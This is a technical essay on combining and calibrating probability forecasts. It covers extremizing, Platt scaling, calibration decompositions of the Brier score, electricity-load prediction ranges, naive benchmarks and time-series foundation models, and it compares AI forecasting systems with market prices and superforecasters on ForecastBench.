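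Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, and two forecasters each examine an independent piece of evidence. Each piece points the right way 70% of the time, so each forecaster says either 70% or 30% and is perfectly calibrated. If the event is going to happen, both say 70% with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. If it is not, both say 70% with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. So when both say 70%, the event happens 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09) = 84.5% of the time, but the average of their forecasts is still 70%.

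The general proof for two forecasters is short. Let $y$ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, and let $\bar{p} = wp_1 + (1-w)p_2$. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are calibrated, then $\mathrm{E}[y p_1] = \mathrm{E}[p_1^2]$ and $\mathrm{E}[y p_2] = \mathrm{E}[p_2^2]$, which gives

$$\mathrm{E}[(y-\bar{p})\,\bar{p}] = w(1-w)\,\mathrm{E}[(p_1-p_2)^2].$$

The left side would be zero if the average were calibrated, so the average can be calibrated only if the forecasters never disagree. If they sometimes disagree, the left side is positive. Since $y - \bar{p}$ averages zero, events then tend to happen more often than the average forecast implies when that forecast is high, and less often when it is low.

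### How much correction is right?

If the two forecasters had read the same evidence, the correct answer would be 70%, because the second forecast would add nothing to the first. If they used the same source on only half of all questions, and nobody knew which half, the event would happen about 75% of the time when both said 70%. The two forecasts look the same in all three cases, so we cannot tell from them how large the correction should be. For this reason, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, model forecasters with partly overlapping information.

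Extremizing starts from the log-odds pool with equal weights and multiplies its log-odds by a factor $d$ that is greater than one:

$$\ln\frac{\hat{p}}{1-\hat{p}} = \frac{d}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

In the example, $d$ should be 2 for independent evidence, 1 for identical evidence and about 1.3 for the case in between. With $n$ independent forecasters and an even prior, $d = n$ is exactly right, because the log-odds from independent evidence add up.

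The even prior matters a great deal. Suppose an event normally happens 10% of the time, and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 30%. Each forecaster's evidence triples the usual probability, and the combined evidence justifies a forecast of 62%. Extremizing with $d = 2$ would instead lower the forecast from 30% to 16%, because it moves probabilities away from 50% rather than away from 10%.

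Peng and colleagues report that in 2014 Baron, Mellers and colleagues gave two reasons for extremizing. One is overlapping information, and the other is that probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%. If the right answer is 95%, a forecaster can be at most 5 points too high but can easily be 30 points too low, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. In the same year, Satopää, Baron and colleagues proposed a model in which a single parameter, like $d$ above, sets how strong the correction is.

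A median is less sensitive to this pull. On the 498 ForecastBench questions that Alur and colleagues used, the public gave about 49 answers per question. The median answer had a Brier score of 0.145, compared with 0.159 for the mean. For superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, the median scored 0.111 and the mean 0.112. The median probably helped the public more because they made more large errors.

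### Platt scaling

Past outcomes can show how much correction a forecast needs. Platt scaling learns the correction in four steps:

1. Collect past forecasts, made without knowledge of the outcomes, and record what happened.
2. Convert each probability to log-odds.
3. Fit a logistic regression of the outcomes on these log-odds. This gives a slope $a$ and an intercept $b$.
4. For a new forecast $p$, calculate the corrected probability $p'$ from

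$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a\ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b.$$

A slope above one moves forecasts away from 50% and a slope below one moves them towards it. With a slope of $\sqrt{3}$ and no intercept, 60% becomes 67%, 70% becomes 81% and 90% becomes 98%. The intercept raises or lowers every forecast, so it can allow for an unusual base rate. In the example with a 10% base rate, a slope of 2 and an intercept of 2.2 turn 30% into the correct 62%.

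Alur and colleagues proved that extremizing is a special case of this method. Without an intercept, the Platt formula is the same as

$$p' = \frac{p^a}{p^a + (1-p)^a}.$$

Now let $G$ be the log-odds pool with equal weights. Converting the average log-odds back to a probability gives

$$G = \frac{\prod_i p_i^{1/n}}{\prod_i p_i^{1/n} + \prod_i (1-p_i)^{1/n}}.$$

Extremizing multiplies the log-odds of $G$ by $d$, which is Platt scaling with a slope of $d$ and an intercept of zero. $G$, described in the paper as the geometric mean of the forecasts, is strictly that mean rescaled so that the probabilities of yes and no sum to one.

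The two corrections still give different probabilities if they start from different averages. Alur and colleagues' system applies Platt scaling to the ordinary mean. With a slope of $\sqrt{3}$, this combines forecasts of 60% and 99% into 91%, while averaging their log-odds and extremizing by the same factor gives 99%. The log-odds version is much more sensitive to one very confident forecaster.

### Do language models hedge?

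Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, and suggest that training on human feedback is the likely cause. Changing the models' instructions made little difference. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model estimated that a 14-year-old swimming record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but gave a final forecast of 97% to allow for unknown risks. The lower figure may have been reasonable, because the forecast period included the Paris Olympics. In an even weaker example, o3 gave a bond index a 60% chance of rising when its historical rate was 61%. The index rose, but one outcome cannot show that 60% was too low.

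The statistical corrections are better evidence. These are the Brier scores on the 498 questions:

| Correction | Fixed factor of $\sqrt{3}$ | Fitted to the other questions in the set | Fitted to a different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremizing in log-odds | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

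Without any correction, the score was 0.1140. Platt scaling with the fixed factor from earlier theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden improved it by 5.6%. Isotonic regression can fit any rising curve, but it was less accurate than Platt scaling and gave almost no improvement when fitted to a different benchmark. Most of the improvement came from forecasts of 20% to 40% and 60% to 80%. The correction barely changes forecasts near 50%, and very confident forecasts that turn out right have little error to remove.

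The 5.6% figure may slightly overstate the gain from Platt scaling. The complete system, including the supervisor that searches again, scored 0.1076, the same score as Platt scaling, while the supervisor's uncorrected forecasts scored 0.1125. If the Platt score includes the supervisor's changes, the correction alone improved the score by 4.4%. The 4.8% gain from extremizing is easier to interpret, because extremizing works on the ten separate forecasts and so cannot include the supervisor's changes.

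Averaging the ten runs explains little of the AI system's caution. It improved the Brier score by only 0.0042, which equals the average variance between runs. If the combined forecasts had a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points across questions, averaging calibrated runs would make them only about 5% too cautious, so the individual runs must already have been too cautious. The superforecasters' median was also too cautious, with a best Platt slope in hindsight of 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the AI system.

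Other models need much less extremizing, or the opposite correction. In a log-odds pool whose weights need not sum to 1, the sum of the weights plays the same role as $d$. For the best log-odds pair in each of Peng and colleagues' 16 groups, this sum ranged from 0.76 to 1.58. Seven groups had a sum below 1, and only two had a sum above 1.1. Those pairs were chosen by their test scores, and the pool had no intercept to correct other biases, but the weights do not suggest that language models generally need a factor of $\sqrt{3}$. Douven's 15 models were far too confident on recent questions, so extremizing their average would have made it worse.

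### Better calibration without a better Brier score

Peng and colleagues measured calibration using the expected calibration error. They sorted forecasts into ten probability ranges, took the gap between the mean forecast and the share of events that happened in each range, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to ranges with more forecasts. With learned linear weights, 68.9% of pairs matched or beat the calibration error of the strongest model in their group, but only 28.1% matched or beat its Brier score. The plain mean matched the strongest model's calibration in only 24.2% of pairs, and learned log-odds weights did so in 26.0%.

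Averaging alone did not produce the high figure. The learned linear weights can also lower every forecast, which is a form of recalibration. The strongest model was also easier to beat because Peng and colleagues chose it for its Brier score and did not recalibrate it. They reported only Brier scores when they tested Platt scaling on single models, so that test cannot show that a pair is better calibrated than one recalibrated model.

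A forecast can become better calibrated without getting a better Brier score because the score also depends on how well the forecast separates likely events from unlikely ones. If all the forecasts in each group $k$ are identical, the Brier score is

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(p_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{calibration penalty}} - \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \bar{y}(1-\bar{y}),$$

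where $n_k$ is the number of forecasts in the group, $p_k$ their probability, $\bar{y}_k$ the share of those events that happened and $\bar{y}$ the share over all $N$ questions. The last term does not depend on the forecaster. For the two forecasters with independent evidence, the parts are:

| Forecast | Calibration penalty | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either forecaster | 0 | 0.040 | 0.210 |
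| Plain average | 0.012 | 0.069 | 0.193 |
| Average after correction | 0 | 0.069 | 0.181 |

Here averaging made calibration worse but improved the Brier score, because the two pieces of evidence together separate the events better. Calibration improves and the Brier score gets worse when a pair of weaker models is well calibrated but has less information than the strongest model.

Small calibration errors also have little effect on the Brier score, because it squares them. If every gap falls from 5 percentage points to 2, the calibration error falls by 60% but the Brier score improves by only 0.002. Some of the measured error is also due to chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an expected calibration error of about 0.045 on 500 independent questions spread evenly over the ten ranges. Peng and colleagues' smallest test sets had about 500 subquestions, many of them related,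 so small differences between a pair and the strongest model are weak evidence that either is better calibrated.

### Combining ranges for electricity load

Probability forecasts of load raise the same problem. Suppose one forecaster expects a peak of 960 MW and another 1,040 MW, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 30 MW. Averaging their distributions means averaging the probabilities they give that the peak will stay below each load level. Averaging their quantiles means averaging the load levels they give for each probability.

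Both methods give a median of 1,000 MW. Averaging the quantiles gives a 90% range from 951 to 1,049 MW, while averaging the distributions gives one from 922 to 1,078 MW, which is 59% wider. The second range is wider because the variance of an averaged distribution includes the disagreement between the individual forecasts as well as the uncertainty within each one (Aastveit, Mitchell and colleagues, 2018, *The Evolution of Forecast Density Combinations in Economics*). The American Survey of Professional Forecasters has averaged its members' distributions since 1968.

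The wider range is not necessarily safer in a useful sense, because it may be far wider than the errors justify. Suppose two unbiased forecasters each correctly state a standard deviation of 30 MW, and we average their forecasts. The table compares the size of the combined forecast's errors with the typical uncertainty that each method gives it.

| Error correlation | Actual standard deviation of the error (MW) | Stated after averaging quantiles | Stated after averaging distributions |
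|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 30 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 28 | 30 | 31 |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Both methods are too cautious unless the errors are perfectly correlated, and averaging distributions is the more cautious of the two. If the members' own ranges are too narrow, the extra width can help, but only by chance. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) describes ways to adjust the width deliberately. One adjusts the spread of each member's distribution before averaging. Another passes the averaged probabilities through a beta distribution's cumulative curve, which can make the range either narrower or wider. Applied to a yes-or-no forecast with both of the curve's parameters set to 3, it turns 70% into 84%, almost exactly the correct combined probability for the two independent forecasters.

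De Vilmarest and colleagues combined the three single-number forecasts of French demand, then fitted a new model of the uncertainty to the combined forecast's errors, so they didn't have to choose between the two kinds of averaging. The combined forecast's errors already reflect any cancellation between the errors of the three forecasts. The resulting ranges were well calibrated.

Ranges need to be judged on their width as well as their coverage, the share of outcomes inside them, because a huge range would contain almost everything. The Winkler score for a 90% range is its width plus 20 times the distance by which the load falls outside it, so lower scores are better. A range from 950 to 1,050 MW scores 100 if it contains the load and 300 if the load is 1,060 MW. In Dudek's European test, the ranges from the random forest's training errors had a median score of 4.1% of load, against 7.2%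 for the quantile regression forest. But the load fell outside the training-error ranges so often that their mean score was 18.4%, against 11.6% for the quantile regression forest.

Dudek also checked all 99 quantiles in each country. For the quantile regression forest, the share of loads below a quantile differed from its stated probability by 3.2 percentage points on average. With 100 independent test hours per country, perfect forecasts would be off by about 3.1 points through chance alone, so chance accounts for almost all of the forest's error. The ranges built from training errors were off by 11.6 points.

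### Recalibrating on recent data

A range that was well calibrated last year may be too narrow now. De Vilmarest and colleagues adjust each quantile using the latest known load:

$$\hat{q}'_t = \hat{q}_t + a\,(y_{t-h} - \hat{q}_{t-h}) + b,$$

where $\hat{q}_t$ is the original quantile forecast for time $t$, $y_{t-h}$ is the load when the forecast is made, and $h$ is the horizon. They fit $a$ and $b$ separately for each quantile and horizon by minimising the quantile loss.

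Suppose the load is normally 1,600 MW below the 95% quantile, and the fitted values are $a = 0.5$ and $b = 800$ MW. If the latest load was only 200 MW below that quantile, the correction raises the next 95% quantile by 700 MW, because demand is running high. If the gap was the usual 1,600 MW, the quantile does not change. The correction greatly improved forecasts for the next few hours. For forecasts more than a day ahead, the latest error was less useful and $b$ mainly widened the range. The values of $a$ and $b$ stay fixed after training, so a lasting change in the size of the errors would require refitting them.

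A simpler method is to rescale the whole range. If a 90% range contained the daily peak on only 80 of the last 100 days, the forecaster can widen it by the factor that would have made it contain the peak on 90. Using fewer days lets the range adapt faster but makes the estimated factor noisier. Over 28 independent days, the share of peaks that fall inside a correct 90% range has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, so a few extra misses in one month are a poor reason to widen it.

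### Before or after combining?

Recalibrating each model before averaging makes sense when the models are miscalibrated in different ways. Suppose one model is too cautious and another too confident. An average of 70% could come from 80% for the cautious model and 60% for the confident one, or the other way round. The first pair is stronger evidence for the event, but correcting only the average would treat both pairs the same. However, each model needs its own record of outcomes, and fitting a slope and an intercept for each of ten models requires 20 parameters.

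Recalibrating the combined forecast takes only two parameters and corrects the underconfidence that averaging adds. Ranjan and Gneiting's result means that correcting the members first cannot replace this step if the members still disagree. It is therefore better to correct only the combined forecast when the record is short. A forecaster with a long record can correct both the members and the combination, or use a logistic regression on all the members' log-odds to estimate the weights and the correction together.

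Forecasters should fit the correction to past questions that resemble the ones they will forecast. When Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to a different benchmark, it improved the Brier score by only 3.2%, less than the fixed factor of $\sqrt{3}$ did. Without suitable past outcomes, a forecaster has to guess the size of the correction, and could even get its direction wrong if the models are overconfident, as Douven's were.

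## When is a naive forecast hard to beat?

A naive forecast is hard to beat when it contains most of the available information, or when most of its error is random. Naive forecasts can also look easier to beat than they are, because researchers choose which one to compare their models with. A model that loses to a strong naive forecast may still be worth keeping, since combining the two can give a more accurate forecast than either alone.

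### Skill scores and the encompassing test

A skill score measures how much a forecast improves on a benchmark. For any error measure where lower is better, it is

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecast's error}}{\text{benchmark's error}}.$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, the benchmark has 0%, and a forecast worse than the benchmark has a negative skill. With MAE, the skill is one minus the relative MAE. In one test by Alur and colleagues, their AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.126. Always forecasting 50% scored 0.25, and the price on a prediction market scored 0.111. The AIA Forecaster therefore had a skill of 50% against the constant forecast and -14% against the market price.

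Changing the benchmark forecast does not change the ranking of forecasters who all answered the same questions, because it affects all their scores equally. Vaticinus Research (2026) confirmed this in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* by subtracting the market price's Brier score from each model's over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, which tests forecasters on unresolved questions. A skill score can therefore help decide whether a forecaster is worth using, but not which of two such forecasters to choose.

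A negative skill does not prove that a forecast is useless. The encompassing test checks whether it still earns a combination weight once the benchmark is included. It regresses the benchmark's error on the gap between the two forecasts:

$$y_t - b_t = w\,(f_t - b_t) + u_t,$$

where $b_t$ is the benchmark, $f_t$ the forecast, $y_t$ the outcome and $u_t$ the remaining error. If $w$ is zero, the benchmark "encompasses" the forecast, which then has nothing to add.

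Let $S_b$ and $S_f$ be the mean squared errors of the benchmark and the forecast, and $D$ the mean squared gap between them. The best weight for two forecasts can then be written as

$$w = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{S_f - S_b}{2D},$$

and it makes the combination's mean squared error $w^2D$ lower than the benchmark's. A worse forecast therefore deserves a positive weight whenever $D$ is larger than $S_f - S_b$.

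Suppose a naive load forecast has an RMSE of 50 MW, a model has an RMSE of 60 MW, and the root-mean-square difference between the two forecasts is 60 MW. The gap between their mean squared errors, $S_f - S_b$, is then 1,100, and the mean squared difference between the forecasts, $D$, is 3,600. The best combination gives the model a weight of 0.35 and has a mean squared error 17% lower than the naive forecast's. If the root-mean-square difference were only 33 MW, the model's weight would be about zero. In Italy, combining the operator's forecast with daily persistence improved it, even though daily persistence had almost five times the error.

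An estimated weight is rarely exactly zero, so forecasters have to check that it is larger than noise would explain. The noise can be large. When Vaticinus Research split each round's questions into random halves, the models' ranking by weight in one half poorly predicted their ranking in the other, with a reliability of 0.22, compared with 0.87 for Brier scores.

### The choice of naive load forecast

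In November 2026, ChandraMohan measured how much the choice of benchmark matters for Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, two time-series foundation models. The test used eight hourly series from three zones of the Moroccan city of Tetouan, three Portuguese meters, the Australian state of Victoria and a French household. Up to four test periods per series and forecast horizons of a day and a week gave 60 cases. ChandraMohan gave the models no weather data and did not train them further on these series, although their pretraining data may have included the Portuguese meters.

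The naive forecasts were daily persistence, weekly persistence, the weekday hybrid and a weighted blend of daily and weekly persistence. For each case, ChandraMohan also picked the one with the lowest MAE over six weeks of validation data and used it as the reference for the six-week test that followed. A win counted as clear only if the 95% interval for the difference in error excluded zero when resampling the data in one-week blocks and again in two-week blocks.

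| Horizon and model | Clear wins over weekly persistence | Clear wins over the chosen reference | Median gain over weekly persistence | Median gain over the chosen reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, Chronos-Bolt | 23 of 30 | 22 of 30 | 36.1% | 18.4% |
| Day, Chronos-2 | 23 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 39.0% | 23.4% |
| Week, Chronos-Bolt | 21 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 17.3% | 11.9% |
| Week, Chronos-2 | 18 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 18.7% | 15.3% |

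Chronos-Bolt's forecasts were identical in both comparisons, but its clear week-ahead wins fell from 21 to 14. Eight clear wins became unclear, and one unclear case became a clear win. For day-ahead forecasts, the median gain roughly halved, but most wins were large enough to remain clear.

The gains over weekly persistence are smaller at the longer horizon partly because weekly persistence uses week-old values at either horizon, so its forecasts do not get worse further ahead. A trained model relies more on the latest load, which becomes less useful for predicting later days.

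In the last quarter of the year in Tetouan's Zone 3, weekly persistence had an MAE of 921, compared with 607 for the chosen reference and 544 for Chronos-Bolt. Chronos-Bolt's error was therefore 41% lower than that of weekly persistence, but 10.5% lower than that of the chosen reference. In Zone 1 in the same quarter, weekly persistence was more accurate than the chosen reference, with an MAE of 814 against 866. Across the 30 week-ahead cases, the chosen reference was more accurate than weekly persistence in 21, equally accurate in four and less accurate in five. ChandraMohan had examined that last quarter in a pilot study, so the two Tetouan examples illustrate the effect without confirming it.

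The average of two past days can be a better forecast than either day alone because averaging cancels some of the noise in each. Suppose each day's load is a fixed pattern plus independent noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Copying one past day gives an error variance of $2\sigma^2$, because the noise in the copied day adds to the noise in the new one. Averaging two past days reduces this to $1.5\sigma^2$, which lowers the RMSE by 13%. Even a forecaster who knew the pattern perfectly would have an error variance of $\sigma^2$, so no forecast can lower the RMSE by more than 29% relative to a copied day, or 18% relative to the two-day average.

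The Portuguese meter repeats last week's value in 99.4% of hours, so weekly persistence, which forecasts that value, leaves almost nothing to improve. ChandraMohan also trained ridge regression and gradient boosting to predict a correction to weekly persistence. These models beat either Chronos model only on this meter, presumably because they learned to correct almost nothing. On the other seven series, they lost to the chosen naive reference in 41 of 52 cases. We can't judge well-trained local models from these results, because the models had at most 84 days of training data and no weather data. The results do show that a far more complicated model can be less accurate than a blend of two old values.

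The win counts are only a rough guide to how the models would perform in other places. Several of the series are related, and each six-week test contains only about five independent weeks. ChandraMohan also didn't combine the Chronos forecasts with the naive ones, so some of the models that failed to win clearly might still have improved their benchmark when combined with it.

### Do pretrained load models need tuning?

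Four other benchmarks from 2026 disagree about whether foundation models can forecast load without tuning (further training on local data). Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, judged the errors of untuned models far too large for running a grid. Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues (2026), in *FETS Benchmark*, found that untuned Chronos-2 was more accurate than tree-based models trained on each dataset.

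The other two had mixed results. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Electrical Load Forecasting Across Grid Levels*, found Chronos-2 the best of ten methods for individual customers but weak for a whole region. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, found it very accurate until they added enough noise to its information about the next day. The benchmarks gave the models very different tasks:

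| Benchmark | Loads | History the foundation models could use | Information about future weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Za'ter and Hodge | Zones of Texas | At most two days | None for the untuned models |
| Obermeier and colleagues | Countries, California, companies, households | About 1 to 12 weeks | Forecasts available at the time |
| Hertel and colleagues | A German region, 200 local feeders, 287 Portuguese customers | Up to 11 months | Mostly observed weather |
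| Kaljevic and colleagues | New England, California, one utility | From 11 days up to 22 months, depending on the model | From perfect to very noisy |

The short history probably explains much of the Texas result. Za'ter and Hodge used five-minute data, so one day was 288 values and the models' input never included the same weekday a week earlier. The models' MAE ranged from 7.8% to 12.3% of peak load, and fell to about 3% after tuning on a year of local data. Hertel and colleagues found that even Chronos-2, a newer model, barely beat a naive forecast with one week of hourly history. A month of history gave nearly the same accuracy as 11 months. In Obermeier and colleagues' tests, accuracy stopped improving after about three weeks of quarter-hourly data.

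Tuning can also make forecasts worse. For the larger loads in Obermeier and colleagues' collection, tuning Chronos-2 on each series separately raised its median RMSE from 3.8% of the average load to 14%. They mention overfitting as one possible cause. Kaljevic and colleagues, however, tuned Chronos-2 on about three and a half years of data and reduced its MAE by 4% to 6.5% when the model had no information about the next day's conditions.

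#### Grid level

Only Hertel and colleagues included a naive forecast, which copied demand from the last day of the same type (working day, Saturday, or Sunday or holiday). Their best model's error was lower than the naive forecast's by 59.6% for the German region, 42.3% for the local feeders and 23.3% for the individual customers.

Combining many customers' demand makes unpredictable noise much smaller relative to the total load. Suppose each home uses 0.5 kW on average, with independent, unpredictable variation of 0.4 kW. The variation is 80% of the average load for one home but only 0.8% for 10,000 homes combined. A large region's remaining errors come mostly from weather and the calendar, which a good model can account for. For one customer, noise limits how accurate any forecast can be, and the 23.3% gain is not far below the 29% limit for independent daily noise.

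Obermeier and colleagues' results fit this explanation. For the larger loads, Chronos-2 with weather data had a median RMSE of 3.8% of the average load, compared with 5.2% for the better of two versions of XGBoost, a tree-based method. For households, the medians were 79% and 78%, so pretraining made almost no difference.

Large regions have more predictable variation, but a model may need local information to predict it. Chronos-2 did badly in the German region around holidays. It forecast too much demand before Christmas, when many people take the whole week off, and its forecasts returned to normal levels too slowly in January. Giving it information about long weekends and school holidays helped, but neural networks trained on the region's data were still more accurate.

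#### Weather and horizon

Kaljevic and colleagues gave the models a day-ahead outlook and then added increasing amounts of noise to it. These are the average percentage errors for New England, with TimesNet, a neural network trained only on local data, for comparison:

| Information about the next day | Chronos-2, untuned | Chronos-2, tuned | TimesNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.44 | 3.23 | 4.02 |
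| Perfect | 1.92 | 1.67 | 1.91 |
| Moderately noisy | 2.80 | 2.46 | 2.19 |
| Very noisy | 9.14 | 7.29 | 5.17 |

All three did worse with very noisy information than with none. A benchmark that uses observed weather, as Hertel and colleagues' mostly does, therefore makes models look better than they would be in use and exaggerates their advantage over a naive forecast, which uses no weather data.

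The New England inputs also included the grid operator's own day-ahead demand forecast, so some of the accuracy in the table may come from that forecast. The natural benchmark would be the operator's forecast by itself, but Kaljevic and colleagues don't report its error.

In Obermeier and colleagues' study, adding weather data improved load forecasts much less than wind and solar forecasts. It reduced Chronos-2's median error by 38% for wind and solar but by only about 7% for the larger loads. Adding weather and calendar data to TimesFM, another foundation model, nearly tripled its error for those loads. The overall ranking across 54 energy datasets is therefore a poor basis for choosing a model to forecast load.

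Untuned models do best at short horizons, where the latest load is most informative. In the German region, Chronos-2 beat every other model on forecasts two to six hours ahead, and for individual customers it led for the first 31 hours. Models trained on local data did better at longer horizons. Chronos-2's lead for individual customers is less impressive than it looks, because its pretraining data included the earlier part of the same series.

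### The market price as a naive forecast

For events, the obvious naive forecast is the price on a prediction market. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens costs 36 cents, the price implies a probability of about 36%. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from markets and other forecasting platforms. For these questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the platform's probability from ten days before their forecasts are due, so a model can get a good score by copying it.

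Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, an analysis of 423,396 resolved forecasts, calculated what copying would earn. ForecastBench reports scores on an index from 0 to 100, where, as Epoch AI explains, 50 corresponds to an uninformed guess. These are the scores on market questions in August 2026:

| Forecast | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
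| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters' median | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Without the price, the test models' forecasts were hardly more accurate than a constant forecast of 50%. Douven found the same for models that could not search for recent news. Including the price made the test models' forecasts far more accurate, but still less accurate than using the price itself as the forecast.

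Dominus tested 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. Of these, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price, and none scored significantly better after a correction for multiple tests. The correction is needed because, with 527 tests, some entries would appear to beat the price by luck. Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which ranks the p-values and compares the $k$-th smallest with $0.05k/527$. The two best results were Cassi's, with a p-value of 0.004, and the superforecasters', with 0.017. For both to pass, their p-values would have had to be below 0.0002.

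This standard is very hard for one or two good forecasters among hundreds of poor ones to meet. Dominus estimated the p-values from 2,000 random resamples, so the smallest possible value was 0.0005, and no entry could pass unless at least six reached that value. More resamples would not have changed the result for these two entries, but failing such a strict test is weak evidence that they had no advantage.

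Dominus argues that these two p-values need no correction because other people had named both forecasters in advance. This argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark included from the start as its human standard, but less convincing for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, singled out Cassi's system because it had the best results, so the choice depended on largely the same data.

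#### Which price did they lose to?

Dominus describes the 442 entries as scoring worse than the market price they were shown, but the significance tests compare them with a newer price, from the day forecasts were due. ForecastBench uses the newer price's error to measure each question's difficulty. On 3,175 questions with both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.077 and the one shown had 0.084. An entry that exactly copied the price it was shown would therefore score almost 0.008 worse than the newer price on average, and over thousands of questions that difference could count as significant.

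The institute told Dominus that it uses the newer price because many entrants have tools and could look it up. That makes it a fair benchmark for those entrants, but not for a model that saw only the older price. Dominus's comparison with the price shown to the systems is simpler and has no significance test. In it, 204 of the 273 systems on the leaderboard, about three-quarters, scored no better than copying that price. This still supports the broad conclusion, but the figure of 442 of 527 overstates how many systems failed to improve on the price they were given.

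### The dispute about parity

AI could match the best human forecasters even if neither beats the market. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, and that Cassi's was the first to rank above them on market questions. Cassi's system combines forecasts from several models by having another model read their reasoning and give a final probability.

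The institute tested whether each leading system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI submissions, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. These are too large to reject equal accuracy, but they do not prove it, because a test with few questions could miss a real difference. Dominus reports the same figures and the institute's warning that the results fit equal accuracy better than an AI lead.

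Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas in Good Judgment's own work they discuss questions and revise their answers. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable over time. By Dominus's count, only 57 of the market questions in the human record have resolved, and on those the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100.

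ForecastBench allows for differences in difficulty by comparing each forecaster with the market on the questions that forecaster answered. This works only if beating the market by a given amount was equally hard in 2024 and 2026. The index also makes old and new scores look different when they are not. If $m$ is a forecaster's average Brier score minus the market's, and $C$ is the market's average Brier score across all the questions, the index is

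$$100\left(1-\sqrt{m+C}\right).$$

The superforecasters' $m$ has stayed at about -0.017. They made no new forecasts between April and August 2026, but their index fell from 80.3 to 75.6 as newer questions raised $C$ from about 0.056 to 0.077. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

Good Judgment also objects that AI systems may simply be copying the market. It cites the institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. That is strong evidence about GPT-4.5, but not about Cassi's system. If Cassi's forecasts had been mere copies, they would not have scored 5.7 points more than the price.

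Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system matched the market but did not beat it. According to its explanations, the system relied heavily on market-based trackers. Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market-implied chance was in the low 90s. The cut happened, but one such success is weak evidence, because moving from 92% to 100% improves the Brier score by only 0.006 if the cut happens and worsens it by far more if it doesn't.

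### Losing to the price and still improving it

The AIA Forecaster is the clearest example of an AI system that was less accurate than the market price but passed an encompassing test. Alur and colleagues used it to forecast 322 prediction-market questions on politics, economics and technology, each on five dates. They fitted non-negative weights summing to one to the system's forecasts and the market price, and did the same for the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from markets.

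| Questions | AIA Forecaster's Brier score | Price's Brier score | Weight on the AIA Forecaster (95% interval) | Combination's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 322 from one market | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.33 (0.12 to 0.47) | 0.106 |
| 76 from ForecastBench | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.87 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.079 |

On the larger set, the combined forecast was about 4% better than the market price. The formula for $w$ gives the system a weight of 0.33 if it typically differed from the market by about 21 percentage points, but almost no weight if the typical gap was 12 points.

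Part of the gain could come from leaked answers, because these events had already happened when the system searched for news about them. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65% of search results revealed something from after the forecast date. In their checks on ForecastBench, the leaks hardly affected the system's score. But a leaked answer is information the old market price lacked, so even a few could inflate the system's weight. In the live test, where leaks were impossible, the market scored 0.111 and the system 0.100, but 64 questions are too few to tell whether that difference is real.

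On the smaller set, adding the price made the AIA Forecaster slightly worse. This doesn't show that the price was uninformative, because the system had probably seen it before the encompassing test began. In a separate comparison on the ForecastBench market questions, seeing the price improved the system's score from 0.085 to 0.075 (lower is better). The test is informative only if the forecast is made without seeing the benchmark.

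Searching mattered more than seeing the price. In the same comparison, a model that could neither search nor see the price scored 0.116. Giving it the price improved its score to 0.103, which was still worse than the price alone, at 0.096.

This helps to reconcile Alur and colleagues' result with a much more pessimistic one from Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems itself. Vaticinus took 370,972 forecasts that ForecastBench had collected from standard language models between 2024 and 2026, and calculated how much each model's forecasts improved the fit of a regression that already contained the price. On average, adding a model's forecasts raised the probability that the regression gave to the actual outcome by only about 0.1%, and newer models did no better than older ones. Adding a superforecaster's forecasts raised it by about 9%.

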